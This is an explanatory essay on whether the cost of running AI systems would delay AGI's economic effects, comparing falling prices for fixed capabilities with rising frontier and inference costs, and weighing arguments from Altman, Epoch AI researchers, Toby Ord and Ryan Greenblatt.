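# Would compute costs limit the economic effects of AGI, or would efficiency gains soon remove the limit?

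## What it costs to run an AI system and how compute could limit AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most economically valuable cognitive work about as well as people. Current systems appear to fall short of that. *Our latest work*, the publications page of the research institute Epoch AI, lists a November 2026 test in which the institute gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of the models, which included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the institute's standard for an employee. One employer's tasks are a small sample, but they are closer to the work in the definition than exam questions are.

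An AGI would run on compute, the processing capacity of AI chips (the word can also mean an amount of calculation). Someone would have to pay for that compute as long as the system ran, and the first AGIs may be expensive to run. If an hour of AI work costs more than an hour of human work, most employers have no reason to buy it, however good it is. That obstacle might last only a year or two if the cost falls quickly. But even cheap AI work would be scarce if there were too few chips to meet demand.

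### Training and inference

A developer pays for compute to produce a model (training) and then to run it (inference). The developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every later user, so a model with a hundred million users has a small training cost per user. Each inference request, however, occupies chips for seconds or hours. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains that inference is therefore a variable cost, and serving more people does not spread it more thinly.

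Epoch AI, working from reports in *The Information*, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training compute and about $2.7 billion for inference compute. It derives the inference figure from a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue. If customers had used Claude twice as much that year, the inference bill would have roughly doubled, while the training bill could have stayed the same. Both have presumably grown a lot since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

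The price a customer pays also differs from the cost of the compute. In the 2025 figures, customers paid $4.5 billion for work that took $2.7 billion of compute to deliver, and the difference went towards training and everything else. A provider can therefore cut prices without technical progress by accepting a thinner margin, or raise them for purely commercial reasons. For example, the software developer Simon Willison reports in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* that Google launched two of its Gemini 4 models at prices it had already scheduled to double on 1 December 2026.

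Inference gets more attention than it used to because much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning (RL), which means training a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL helps mainly by enabling a model to make good use of longer outputs, with more reasoning, tool use and drafting. Users have to pay for the longer output on every task where they want the better results. Researchers use the term inference scaling for improving results by letting a model use more compute on each task. Epoch AI accepts much of Ord's account of the mechanism but doubts that the added expense will remain a burden, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability has been falling fast.

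### Tokens and the cost of a task

Providers bill inference by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. OpenAI charges separately for input tokens (text given to the model), cached input tokens (text the system has recently processed and kept, which is much cheaper) and output tokens (text the model generates, including its reasoning before an answer). The bill is the sum of each count multiplied by its rate.

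The price per token is what a provider charges for tokens, usually quoted per million, regardless of what they achieve. The cost per task is that price times the number of tokens used to finish the task. People often treat the price per token as the cost of the work, which can be badly misleading.

Take two models on Anthropic's current price list. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20, exactly half. Suppose that Fable 5.2 finishes some task in 50,000 output tokens and that Opus 5.5 needs 200,000, four times as many. These token counts are invented, and the sum leaves out input tokens to keep it short:

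| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens used | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | 50,000 | $2.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | 200,000 | $4.00 |

The model with half-price tokens costs twice as much.

Real gaps can be larger than this. Willison reproduces a chart from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, which shows that running the company's benchmark cost $7,260 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $5,324 with GPT-6 Astra. Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50. Sonnet's bill was therefore about a third higher even though its tokens were one-fifth the price. If both models had the same mix of input and output, Sonnet must have used nearly seven times as many tokens.

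Conversely, two models can have the same token prices but differ greatly in cost per task. In Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card from the end of August, Claude Fable 5.1 had the same $10 and $50 token prices as GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that the two earned the same score on its Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests. Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and cost $3.26, while Fable 5.1 used 78,000 and cost $7.63.

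Astra's 27,000 output tokens cost $1.35 at list price, less than half of the $3.26. The rest went on text that the model read. The cost of reading matters more as models turn into agents, which work through a task in many steps, using tools, and must reread the record of their work at each step. An agent that takes 100 steps and writes 1,000 tokens at each one produces 100,000 tokens but reads about five million. At the prices Willison gives for GPT-6.2 Astra ($8 per million tokens for input, $0.40 for cached input, $40 for output), the task would cost about $44 without caching and about $7 with it. Quartz (2026) cites a Stanford study which found that agentic coding tasks use 1,000 times more tokens than ordinary chat and code reasoning. Most of what people hope an AGI would do looks more like agentic work than like chat.

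The cost per task also depends on the settings a customer chooses. Most providers let customers choose how much effort a model puts in, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the number of output tokens Fable 5.1 used varied by a factor of 11 across its effort settings. The top setting scored 66 on the version of the index then in use and cost $3.76 per task, 38% more than the setting below it, which scored 65 and cost $2.72. Customers also pay more for speed. On its September price list, OpenAI charged $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra at the standard rate, $100 in fast mode, and $25 for batch jobs, which can be delayed.

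Failed attempts also add to the cost of a task. If an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is c/p, so a task costs $6 on average if each $3 attempt works half the time. This assumes that attempts are independent and that checking the results is free. In a lot of professional work, checking would cost more than the tokens.

### Old capabilities, new capabilities and the human wage

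"The cost of AI" can mean two things. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price, at a given date, of reaching a fixed level of performance. The frontier cost is the cost of running the best system available at a given date at its best performance. The two have recently moved in opposite directions. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, while the cost of running frontier models rose three- to eighteenfold a year. In an extreme case nearly two years ago, OpenAI spent roughly $3,000 per task running its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

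When an AGI first appeared, it would be the best system available, so its users would pay the frontier cost. The question would then be how fast the fixed-capability price, meaning the price of that same level of ability, would fall.

Neither measure shows whether AI work is expensive compared with human work. That comparison requires the hourly cost, which is the cost of having an AI do a task divided by the hours a skilled human would need for it. If an AI does a job for $40 that would take a person eight hours, its hourly cost is $5, however long the AI takes.

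A common measure of AI ability also uses human hours. This measure, called the time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to the website Globaia, the research organisation METR has measured time horizons from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

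An AI can be expensive to run on a task but still have a modest cost per hour of human work it replaces. Epoch AI imagines that the first AI able to replicate the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 to do so. If the job would take people 100 hours, the AI costs $500 per hour of their work, and few would use it. If it would take them 1,000 hours, the AI costs $50 per hour, which is in the range of what a skilled professional earns.

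The definition of AGI matters here because the one given at the start requires a system to do the work about as well as people but sets no limit on price. A system that matched people at $1,000 an hour would meet it. Its developer could fairly announce AGI, but almost no employer would replace anyone, because people would still do nearly all of the same work for less. A system that matched people at their wage would have much larger economic consequences and could arrive years later. A forecast of AGI that leaves out the price could refer to either system.

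### Three separate questions

Arguments about compute and AGI often slide between three questions:

- What would an AGI cost per hour when it first appears?
- How fast would that cost then fall?
- How much AI work could the world's chips do in total?

Whether compute costs would soon stop mattering depends on how fast they fall. High running costs would delay AGI's economic effects only if they started far enough above human wages that most uses had to wait for them to fall. Whether total compute would limit the pace of those effects depends on how many hours of AI work all the chips together could supply, however cheap each hour became.

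The starting cost and the speed of the fall combine in a simple way. Call the starting hourly cost C, the human wage w and the factor by which the cost falls each year r. The number of years until the AI costs no more than the person is then

t = log(C / w) / log(r)

With a wage of $50 an hour, the formula gives these delays:

| Starting hourly cost | Cost falls 10x a year | Cost falls 5x a year | Cost falls 2x a year |
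|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1.0 years | 1.4 years | 3.3 years |
| $5,000 | 2.0 years | 2.9 years | 6.6 years |
| $50,000 | 3.0 years | 4.3 years | 10.0 years |

The first two rates are the ends of the range that Gundlach and colleagues report for existing benchmarks. Nobody knows whether they would hold for the much harder work of an AGI, so the last column covers the case where they do not. Multiplying the starting cost by ten adds only one year at the fastest rate but more than three at the slowest. A high launch price therefore adds little delay unless costs also fall slowly, and anyone who expects a long delay needs a reason to think they would.

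The formula gives the date at which one hour of AI work becomes competitive, but it doesn't account for whether enough chips exist for a firm that wants a million hours. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power is equivalent to about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison. The amount of work a stock of chips can do depends heavily on the model it runs. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models.

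Price and quantity are connected, though. A technical improvement that halves the compute needed for an hour of work halves the cost of that hour and doubles the hours that the same chips can supply. But if buyers want more hours than the chips can supply, they bid against each other, and the price stays above the cost of providing the service. This may already be happening. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises a commentary by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, who estimate that the supply of tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. Epoch AI labels the piece informal and warns that direct comparisons are difficult, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. If demand kept growing faster than supply until AGI arrived, chip owners would keep some of the fall in compute cost as higher margins, and employers would wait longer for cheap AI labour than the table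 suggests.

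## The case that compute costs would soon stop mattering

The view that running costs are a temporary problem relies on one trend, the fall in the price of whatever AI can already do. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. Someone builds an AGI that runs at some price, however high.
2. The price of any fixed level of AI capability falls by a roughly constant factor each year.
3. The price of AGI-level work keeps falling in the same way after the first AGI appears.
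4. So, wherever the price started, it soon drops below a human wage.

The people who hold this view rarely set it out so formally, and some of them vouch for only part of it.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. As an example, the price per token by his figures fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Over a year and a half, that is about 28-fold a year, much faster than his general rate of tenfold. He contrasted the tenfold annual fall with Moore's law, which he gave as a doubling every 18 months, or about 1.6-fold a year.

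Fortune (2025) reported Altman's claim that "intelligence too cheap to meter" was close to delivery. In *Three Observations*, he wrote that anyone in 2035 should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone combined had in 2025. If his tenfold-a-year rule held for the whole decade, it would give a factor of ten billion, slightly more than the number of people alive. That roughly matches his prediction, though he doesn't say he worked it out this way. His example of the rule covered only about a year and a half, and he runs a company that sells AI.

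Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI made a more careful version of the argument in his reply to Toby Ord. He pointed out that Ord's cost analysis included only models that were state of the art at release, so it can't show how much cheaper each capability became afterwards.

Denain's main example comes from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, at high reasoning effort, needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 matched that score at low effort with about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the 8.6-fold drop in tokens cut the total cost only about threefold. A threefold cut in eight months is about fivefold a year, the bottom of the five- to tenfold range that Denain gives for the general trend. This example compares only two models from one company, so it can't establish the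 general trend.

The economic-model example in the previous section, in which replicating a web interface with AI costs $50,000, is also Denain's. If costs fell tenfold a year, which he presents as the most aggressive case, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At fivefold a year, it would cost $10,000 and then $2,000. If the same job took people 100 hours at $50 an hour, or $5,000, the AI would match their cost after one year at the faster rate and after about 17 months at the slower one.

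David Roodman and Lynette Bye, also of Epoch AI, report a faster fall in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). They describe estimates that the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year on average. They compare this to a new car dropping from $50,000 to $296 in two years, and they know of no transformative technology that has become cheaper so quickly. They don't forecast that the trend will continue, and they say only the coming years can show whether it will. Their estimates support the claim about past prices but don't cover AGI.

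Others go further. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI wrote that if the trends hold, any AI capability that exists today will soon be very cheap. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok enthusiastically cites the 13-fold figure and argues that it makes cheap open models less of a threat to the leading developers, because those developers' prices for any given level of performance are falling too. The blog post *What if AGI is Free?*, written the same week as Altman's, considers what would happen if anyone could run an AGI for almost nothing. It mentions a founder who had told his team never to worry about model costs, which had been a good bet over the previous year.

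### How long the wait would be

The previous section's formula for the wait follows directly from a constant yearly factor. With C for the starting hourly cost, w for the wage and r for the yearly factor, the cost is C/r after one year, C/r² after two, and C/rᵗ after t years. The AI matches the person when C/rᵗ = w, which means rᵗ = C/w. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = ln(C / w) / ln(r)

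Take an AGI that starts at $10,000 an hour and competes with a professional who costs $100 an hour. Its cost has to fall a hundredfold, and ln(100) is about 4.6. If costs fall tenfold a year, ln(10) is about 2.3, so the wait is two years. The table adds other rates, along with starting costs ten times lower and ten times higher:

| Yearly factor | Same fall as a percentage | Wait from $1,000 an hour | Wait from $10,000 an hour | Wait from $100,000 an hour |
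|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13x | 92% | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 10x | 90% | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 5x | 80% | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 3x | 67% | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.67x | 40% | 4.5 years | 9.0 years | 13.5 years |
| 1.37x | 27% | 7.3 years | 14.6 years | 21.9 years |

The main strength of the argument is that if the price falls fast enough, even a very bad guess about the starting price has little effect on the predicted date. Suppose a forecaster guesses $10,000 an hour when the true price is $100,000. The predicted date is wrong by only 11 months if the price falls 13x a year, but by more than seven years if it falls 1.37x a year.

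Mistakes about the rate matter more, especially when the rate is low. Halving the yearly factor from 10x to 5x adds about 10 months to the hundredfold case, while halving it from 3x to 1.5x adds about seven years.

If the cost of AI fell quickly, occupations at very different levels of pay would also become cheaper to automate than to staff at almost the same time. Someone who earns $400 an hour costs 16 times as much as someone who earns $25. If AI could do both jobs equally well and its cost fell 10x a year, it would undercut the better-paid worker first and the other about 14 months later. At 1.37x a year, the gap would be nearly nine years.

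An employer is indifferent between AGI and a human worker when the compute cost equals the wage. For the compute bill to become negligible, say a tenth of the wage, the cost has to fall another tenfold. Starting from $10,000 an hour, reaching that level takes three years in total if costs fall 10x a year, and about 22 years if they fall 1.37x a year.

The top three rows of the table come from Altman, Denain, and Roodman and Bye. The 3x row is close to the slower of two results that Gundlach and colleagues cite from earlier work. Those results put the yearly fall in the cost of a correct answer at about 3.2-fold on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam and 24.5-fold on an easier set of problems. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives some support for slower rates. Its quality-adjusted index of more than 21,000 posted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 2.1-fold. At that rate, a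 hundredfold fall would take 6.3 years.

### The price of the first AGI

A premise of the argument is that someone can build an AGI. Current systems appear to fall short, but the premise is reasonable because the argument is about what happens after AGI arrives.

The phrase "at some price" is a bigger problem, because the price probably depends on when AGI appears. If the cost of running frontier models kept rising three- to eighteenfold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, an AGI that arrived a year later would start at a higher price and take longer to become affordable. If frontier costs rose threefold a year and the price of a given capability fell tenfold, each year's delay in arrival would add about half a year to that wait. If frontier costs rose eighteenfold and prices fell only fivefold, each year's delay would add 1.8 years.

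Those are probably overestimates. The frontier figures measure the cost of running benchmarks, and newer models often attempt harder tasks that would also take people longer. The cost per hour of human work replaced could therefore have risen much less than the total cost. In a footnote, Denain credits the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with a similar point, that even the initial costs matter only relative to what people would charge.

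### Whether the yearly factor is constant

The formula assumes that prices fall by the same factor every year, but Roodman and Bye found that they fall fastest just after a level of performance is first reached. The price of that performance initially drops 66% a quarter, a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, it drops 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year.

This slowdown does less damage to the argument than one might expect. Suppose that the pace (measured in logarithms) slides evenly from 75x to 4.7x over two years and then stays at 4.7x. The table compares the result with a constant 13x:

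| Total fall needed | Wait at a constant 13x a year | Wait if the pace slows from 75x to 4.7x |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000-fold | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 10,000-fold | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |

If the first AGI costs a hundred times a human wage, the actual pattern of falling costs supports the argument better than a constant rate would, because most of the fall happens in the fast early period. The slowdown adds time only if the first AGI costs thousands of times a human wage. The delay could still be long if the pace kept slowing after two years, but the benchmark series behind these figures starts only in 2023, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026).

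Roodman and Bye suggest that prices fall fast at first because the first company to reach a new level of performance can briefly charge a premium, which competition and better technology then remove. Their study does not test this explanation, as the Portuguese technology site Pplware notes in *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. If they are right, part of the measured fall comes from shrinking margins, and the compute needed for the work is falling more slowly than the price.

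The early fall in price would then depend on competition, which has been strong so far. Epoch AI found in its review of 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. If the first AGI had several rivals within a year, its developer would have to cut the price. A developer with a long lead could keep charging just under the human wage, however cheap the compute became, and employers would gain little. But high prices would then come from market power, not the cost of compute.

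Subsidies could also distort the trend. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, suggested that investors are paying for part of the price cuts and that the curve would be much flatter if the figures included AI companies' losses. In their most striking comparison, Roodman and Bye report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched the score of its o3 model on GPQA Diamond, a science exam, at 1/725 of the cost less than 18 months later. An investor wrote in the blog post *There's not enough AI* that OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% at once, which could have been either a bid for customers or a real breakthrough in cost. Outsiders can't tell which. The cut was large, but a fivefold reduction is still much smaller than a 725-fold one.

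There is also some evidence against a general subsidy. By the estimates in the previous section, Anthropic's customers paid considerably more in 2025 than the compute for their work cost. Anthropic seems to have made large losses overall because of training, while charging more than its inference costs. If so, it could cover the cost of inference at those prices without investors' help.

Zhu finds that the buyer's price per completed task has stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used faster than token prices fell. This result is harder to reconcile with the argument because, taken at face value, it gives a yearly factor of 1 and an infinite wait. But Denain also counts tokens and still finds steep falls, as do Roodman and Bye. Part of the difference is probably that Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model able to reach a given score, whereas Zhu's data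 cover 3,208 models, most of which can't have been the cheapest at their level. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model gets something close to the 13-fold fall, but Pplware points out that real users don't switch like that and so save less.

An employer deciding whether to replace a $100-an-hour professional would have a strong reason to look for the cheapest adequate model, so the fast series is the better guide to what would be possible. Zhu's series is probably closer to what typical customers have experienced.

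### Whether AGI-level work would get cheaper in the same way

All measurements so far are of abilities well short of AGI. Denain gives three reasons why the fall in costs might slow or be less impressive than it looks.

One possible limit on falling prices is that models may have a minimum useful size. Much of the past fall in price came from getting smaller models to do what larger ones did before, partly through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Denain thinks there is probably a number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) below which a model is too small to be a strong general agent, however its developer distils it. If AGI needed a model of that size or larger, its price could fall quickly for a while and then stop falling.

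If an AGI's price fell from $10,000 an hour to $1,000 in its first year, and better models or methods could then bring no further savings, the price would fall only as fast as computing got cheaper. Computing became 1.51 times cheaper each year between 1940 and 2001, according to an Epoch AI figure reported by Pplware. At that rate, the price would take another 5.6 years to reach $100, for a total of 6.6 years, compared with two years if it kept falling tenfold a year. AI chips might well improve faster than computers did in the last century, but that isn't enough reason to expect a tenfold drop every year from chips alone.

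Denain also warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, meaning that they fail more easily on unfamiliar work. This is a serious worry for AGI, which has to be general by definition. A small model could match a large one on a thousand test questions and still be much worse at an employee's job, where the tasks change from week to week. The cheap model would then not be an AGI, and its price would not show what an AGI costs.

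Benchmarks may also overstate how capable cheap models are, because distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on them and developers can train models specifically for well-known tests. The distortion could be large. When Zhu left out benchmarks flagged for contamination (where test questions may have leaked into training data), the ranking of the models barely changed, but the price index moved by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the size of the whole measured decline. We can therefore be much more confident that prices have fallen than about the exact yearly rate.

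Even for real abilities, prices may fall unevenly. *What if AGI is Free?* predicts that models will keep improving at work a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, but lag in qualitative work, where good training data is harder to generate. Roodman and Bye's figures are at least compatible with this, since prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. But mathematics and games are both easy to score, and an AGI would also have to draft contracts and manage projects. These benchmarks don't measure how fast the price of that kind of work would fall.

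Compute is only part of the cost of finished work. Altman imagined a software agent that could handle tasks of up to a couple of days but would need lots of human supervision. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article, who goes by Mira, argued that real work also involves retries, checking and a person who signs it off, and that the price of all this would fall much more slowly. If each hour of AI work needs 15 minutes of supervision by someone who costs $100 an hour, that hour will cost at least $25 even with free compute. This is a good reason to expect slower economic effects, but if anything it suggests that compute would stop mattering because another cost would become the limit.

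Compute costs might also fall faster after AGI arrived. Altman expects AGI to make scientific progress much faster, and research into cheaper AI would presumably benefit too. An AI company might pay $10,000 an hour for an AGI that worked on this, even when no ordinary employer would, because any saving would apply to every hour of AI work it sold afterwards. But there would have to be large savings left to find, and if AGI needed a model of some minimum size, that would limit the savings however good the researchers were.

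### Buyers who always want the newest system

Critics also object that people want to buy the best system available rather than a fixed capability, and that the best system's price need not fall. In the Hindustan Times article *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Amit Kapoor and Sheen Zutshi argue that users buy a whole product, whose price can change differently from the cost of reproducing an old capability.

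Recent prices partly support this. According to *There’s not enough AI*, the price of output tokens from Google's flagship Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 per million over four generations. The post also estimates that premium models cost 13 times as much as the cheapest tier for about a fifth more intelligence, and many customers still pay for them.

Altman says that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If he is right, each equal step up in intelligence would multiply the resources needed, so the best system would stay expensive even as every older level of intelligence got cheaper. Ben Cottier describes both trends in his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*.

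The objection is weaker for AGI, though, because an employer compares an AI with a person, and a person's ability doesn't double every few months. Once an AI can do a bookkeeper's job for $10 an hour, the employer can automate that job, whatever a newer system costs. If the employer instead pays $1,000 an hour for a better system, it presumably expects the extra quality to be worth the money. Such high spending would be a sign that AI was having large economic effects.

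The objection works better for jobs in which people compete directly. A law firm whose opponents use a stronger system may get little value from last year's model, even if that model is as good as a human lawyer and nearly free. The same goes for traders and people defending computer networks. In such fields, firms that couldn't afford the newest system would remain at a disadvantage for as long as the best systems kept improving.

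The argument also holds if the first systems that developers call AGI are not quite good enough. Suppose a system matches people on most tasks but makes too many serious mistakes to work unsupervised, and a reliable version arrives two years later at $10,000 an hour. The earlier system may be very cheap by then, but the reliable one would still have to fall from its own launch price. If that price fell tenfold a year, it would reach $100 an hour after two more years. Employers would then have affordable, reliable AI workers four years after the first announcement of AGI, and the price of compute would account for two of those years.

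## The case that high running costs would buy time

Toby Ord thinks a high launch price for AGI would matter a great deal while it lasted, and that it might last longer than people expect. He explained in a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that if human-level AI cost 10 cents an hour, companies would immediately try to move all kinds of jobs onto it. If it cost $10,000 an hour, it might not change much at first, and AGI would then enter the economy only as fast as its price fell.

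Ord's figure of $10,000 an hour comes from a hypothetical. The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took roughly 100 times more compute, and he supposed that AI would need two more steps of that size to transform the world, or 10,000 times more compute in all. If developers could make those steps through training, the system might cost $1 an hour to run, but if they had to make them through inference, every task would need 10,000 times more compute and the system would cost $10,000 an hour. This assumes that 100 times more inference compute matches 100 times more training compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord later assumed that it would take 1,000 times more inference compute, which would put the same system at $1 million an hour. The example shows why Ord cares whether the next gains come from training or from inference, but it is no guide to what an AGI would cost.

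### What an hour of AI work cost in METR's tests

METR's time-horizon graph leaves out the cost of running the models. Ord tries to fill that gap in his December 2025 essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* By his figures, over seven years models' parameter counts grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they used per task grew about 100,000-fold. If task length and cost per task both tripled every year, the cost of AI relative to human wages would stay the same. If cost grew faster than length, the best systems would become less competitive with people even as they became more capable.

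Ord uses the hourly cost from the first section, measured for an attempt at a task as long as the model's 50% time horizon. He asked METR for its cost data, but METR explained that its total spending wouldn't answer the question. METR wants to find each model's best performance whatever the cost, so it keeps spending until the results stop improving, and sometimes long after that.

Instead, Ord used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which shows the time horizon that several models reach at different levels of spending. Both axes are logarithmic, so any fixed hourly cost appears as a straight line with a slope of 1 (ten times the money buys ten times the hours). For each model, Ord drew the line of this kind that just touches the model's curve. The point of contact, which he calls the sweet spot, is where the model's hourly cost is lowest. Beyond it, spending rises faster than the time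 horizon. Eventually the curve gets so flat that 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord calls this the saturation point and admits that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

A human software engineer cost $120 an hour at best on this chart. The models' sweet spots ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, so all of them could do some work for much less than a person. The trouble came with longer tasks:

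| Model | At the cheaper end | At the more expensive end |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour at its sweet spot | $13 an hour where its final plateau begins |
| GPT-5 | about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks | $120 an hour on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 an hour at its sweet spot | $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |

Running GPT-5 cost roughly $10 in total for a 45-minute task and $240 for a 2-hour one, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. These figures are per attempt, and half of the attempts fail. Even if a user could spot failures for free and try again, o3 at its full horizon would cost $700 per hour of successful work.

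The dollar figures are too old to show what current systems cost, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and the other two models earlier that year. The chart also covers only a handful of models, and METR was then estimating the prices of OpenAI's models from those of the older o1. Ord suspects that the true costs were several times lower, and he warns against relying on the comparison with human wages. Some models also did not submit their answers until the last possible moment, which makes their curves look flat and then jump at the end.

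METR's later chart for GPT-5.1 Codex covers more models and shows tokens instead of dollars. Ord finds the same correlation there between time horizon and tokens used. The gap between OpenAI's models and the rest is smaller than in the dollar chart, which fits his suspicion about the prices.

The chart is good evidence that a model's hourly cost climbs steeply as it nears the limit of its ability. If METR had the price of o3's tokens wrong, o3's curve would move left or right without changing shape, and the hourly cost at its full horizon would still be about nine times the cost at its sweet spot. For Grok 4, the ratio is about 30. Headlines about time horizons describe models at this expensive limit. If prices fell tenfold a year, work at the limit would take 11 to 18 months to become as cheap as work at the sweet spot had been.

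Ord also concludes that hourly costs are rising exponentially from one model to the next, so practical use of AI agents will fall further and further behind METR's trend. He calls the evidence moderate, but it seems weaker than that. He himself describes a weak correlation between a model's sweet-spot cost and the length of task it can do there. Grok 4 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same $0.40 sweet spot, and the models that looked expensive came from the company whose prices METR was estimating. Denain's objection from the previous section, that the analysis covers only models that were new and at the frontier, applies here too.

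### Longer tasks also cost more when people do them

Ryan Greenblatt argues that AI costs matter only relative to what people would charge for the same work. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, he uses the term "inference scaling" only for gains that come from raising the AI's cost as a fraction of the human cost, not for spending more on a task just because it is bigger.

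He expects each model to have a range of task lengths over which doubling the length roughly doubles the cost, as it does for people. Past that range, extra spending achieves less and less. A better model mostly extends the range. Suppose one model does 10-hour tasks at 5% of the human cost and its successor does 20-hour tasks at the same 5%. Each task now costs twice as much, but AI is no closer to costing as much as a person, and developers could repeat the improvement many times.

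Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with some exceptions. For example, he thinks AI's gold-medal-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably depended on using much more compute relative to the human cost. His charts illustrate the argument with invented data, so they aren't evidence that he is right about 2025.

Ord already divides cost by human hours, so he and Greenblatt largely agree about what to measure, but they disagree about which way it has moved. A commenter on Greenblatt's article suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons do. The numbers in the first section allow a crude version of that test. Time horizons doubled about 15 times in seven years, or grew roughly fourfold a year, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate that frontier running costs grew three- to eighteenfold a year. The hourly cost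 would fall by a quarter each year at the low end of that range and rise 4.5-fold at the high end. The two sets of figures come from different tests over different periods, so the comparison can't settle the matter, but it suggests that neither man's view is obviously wrong.

### Whether developers have to buy progress with inference

Ord has another reason to expect high running costs, which doesn't depend on METR's chart. He thinks developers have stopped getting much from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns by predicting text. Since late 2024 they have relied on RL instead. RL improves a model's answers at any given length and also lets the model make good use of much longer answers.

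In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tries to separate the effects of RL and inference scaling by comparing base models with the reasoning models that developers made from them using RL. He credited RL with the improvement at a fixed number of tokens, and inference scaling with the further improvement that appeared as the model used more. Ord (2025) attributed 82%, 63% and 92% of the gains on the benchmarks he examined to inference scaling. In one of his examples, the reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens as the base model. The first round of RL added only about 1% to the cost of training, so most of the expense of the improvement came from running the model each time it was used.

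A developer might hope to replace those long answers with more RL training, which it pays for only once. Ord estimates that this is a very bad trade. His main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot the score on AIME, a mathematics exam, against compute on a logarithmic scale covering a factor of about 100. The estimate works like this:

1. With 100 times more inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to about 80%. That is 60 points, or 30 points for each tenfold increase.
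2. With 100 times more RL compute, it rose from about 33% to about 66%. That is 16.5 points for each tenfold increase, which Ord treats as half the rate for inference, or 15 points.
3. At 15 points for each tenfold increase, a gain of 60 points takes four of them, or 10,000 times more RL compute.

Matching an x-fold increase in inference takes about x² times as much RL, but the exact multiple is very sensitive to the slope. If the slope were 16.5 points instead of 15, matching a 100-fold increase in inference would take about 4,300 times as much RL rather than 10,000.

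Ord checked the rule against later models. A graph from the launch of o3 shows the AIME score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold, which is close to what he expected. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which also fits the rule. A comparison of o3 and GPT-5 on two other benchmarks fits too, but this is weaker support because Ord uses the rule itself to infer how much RL went into GPT-5.

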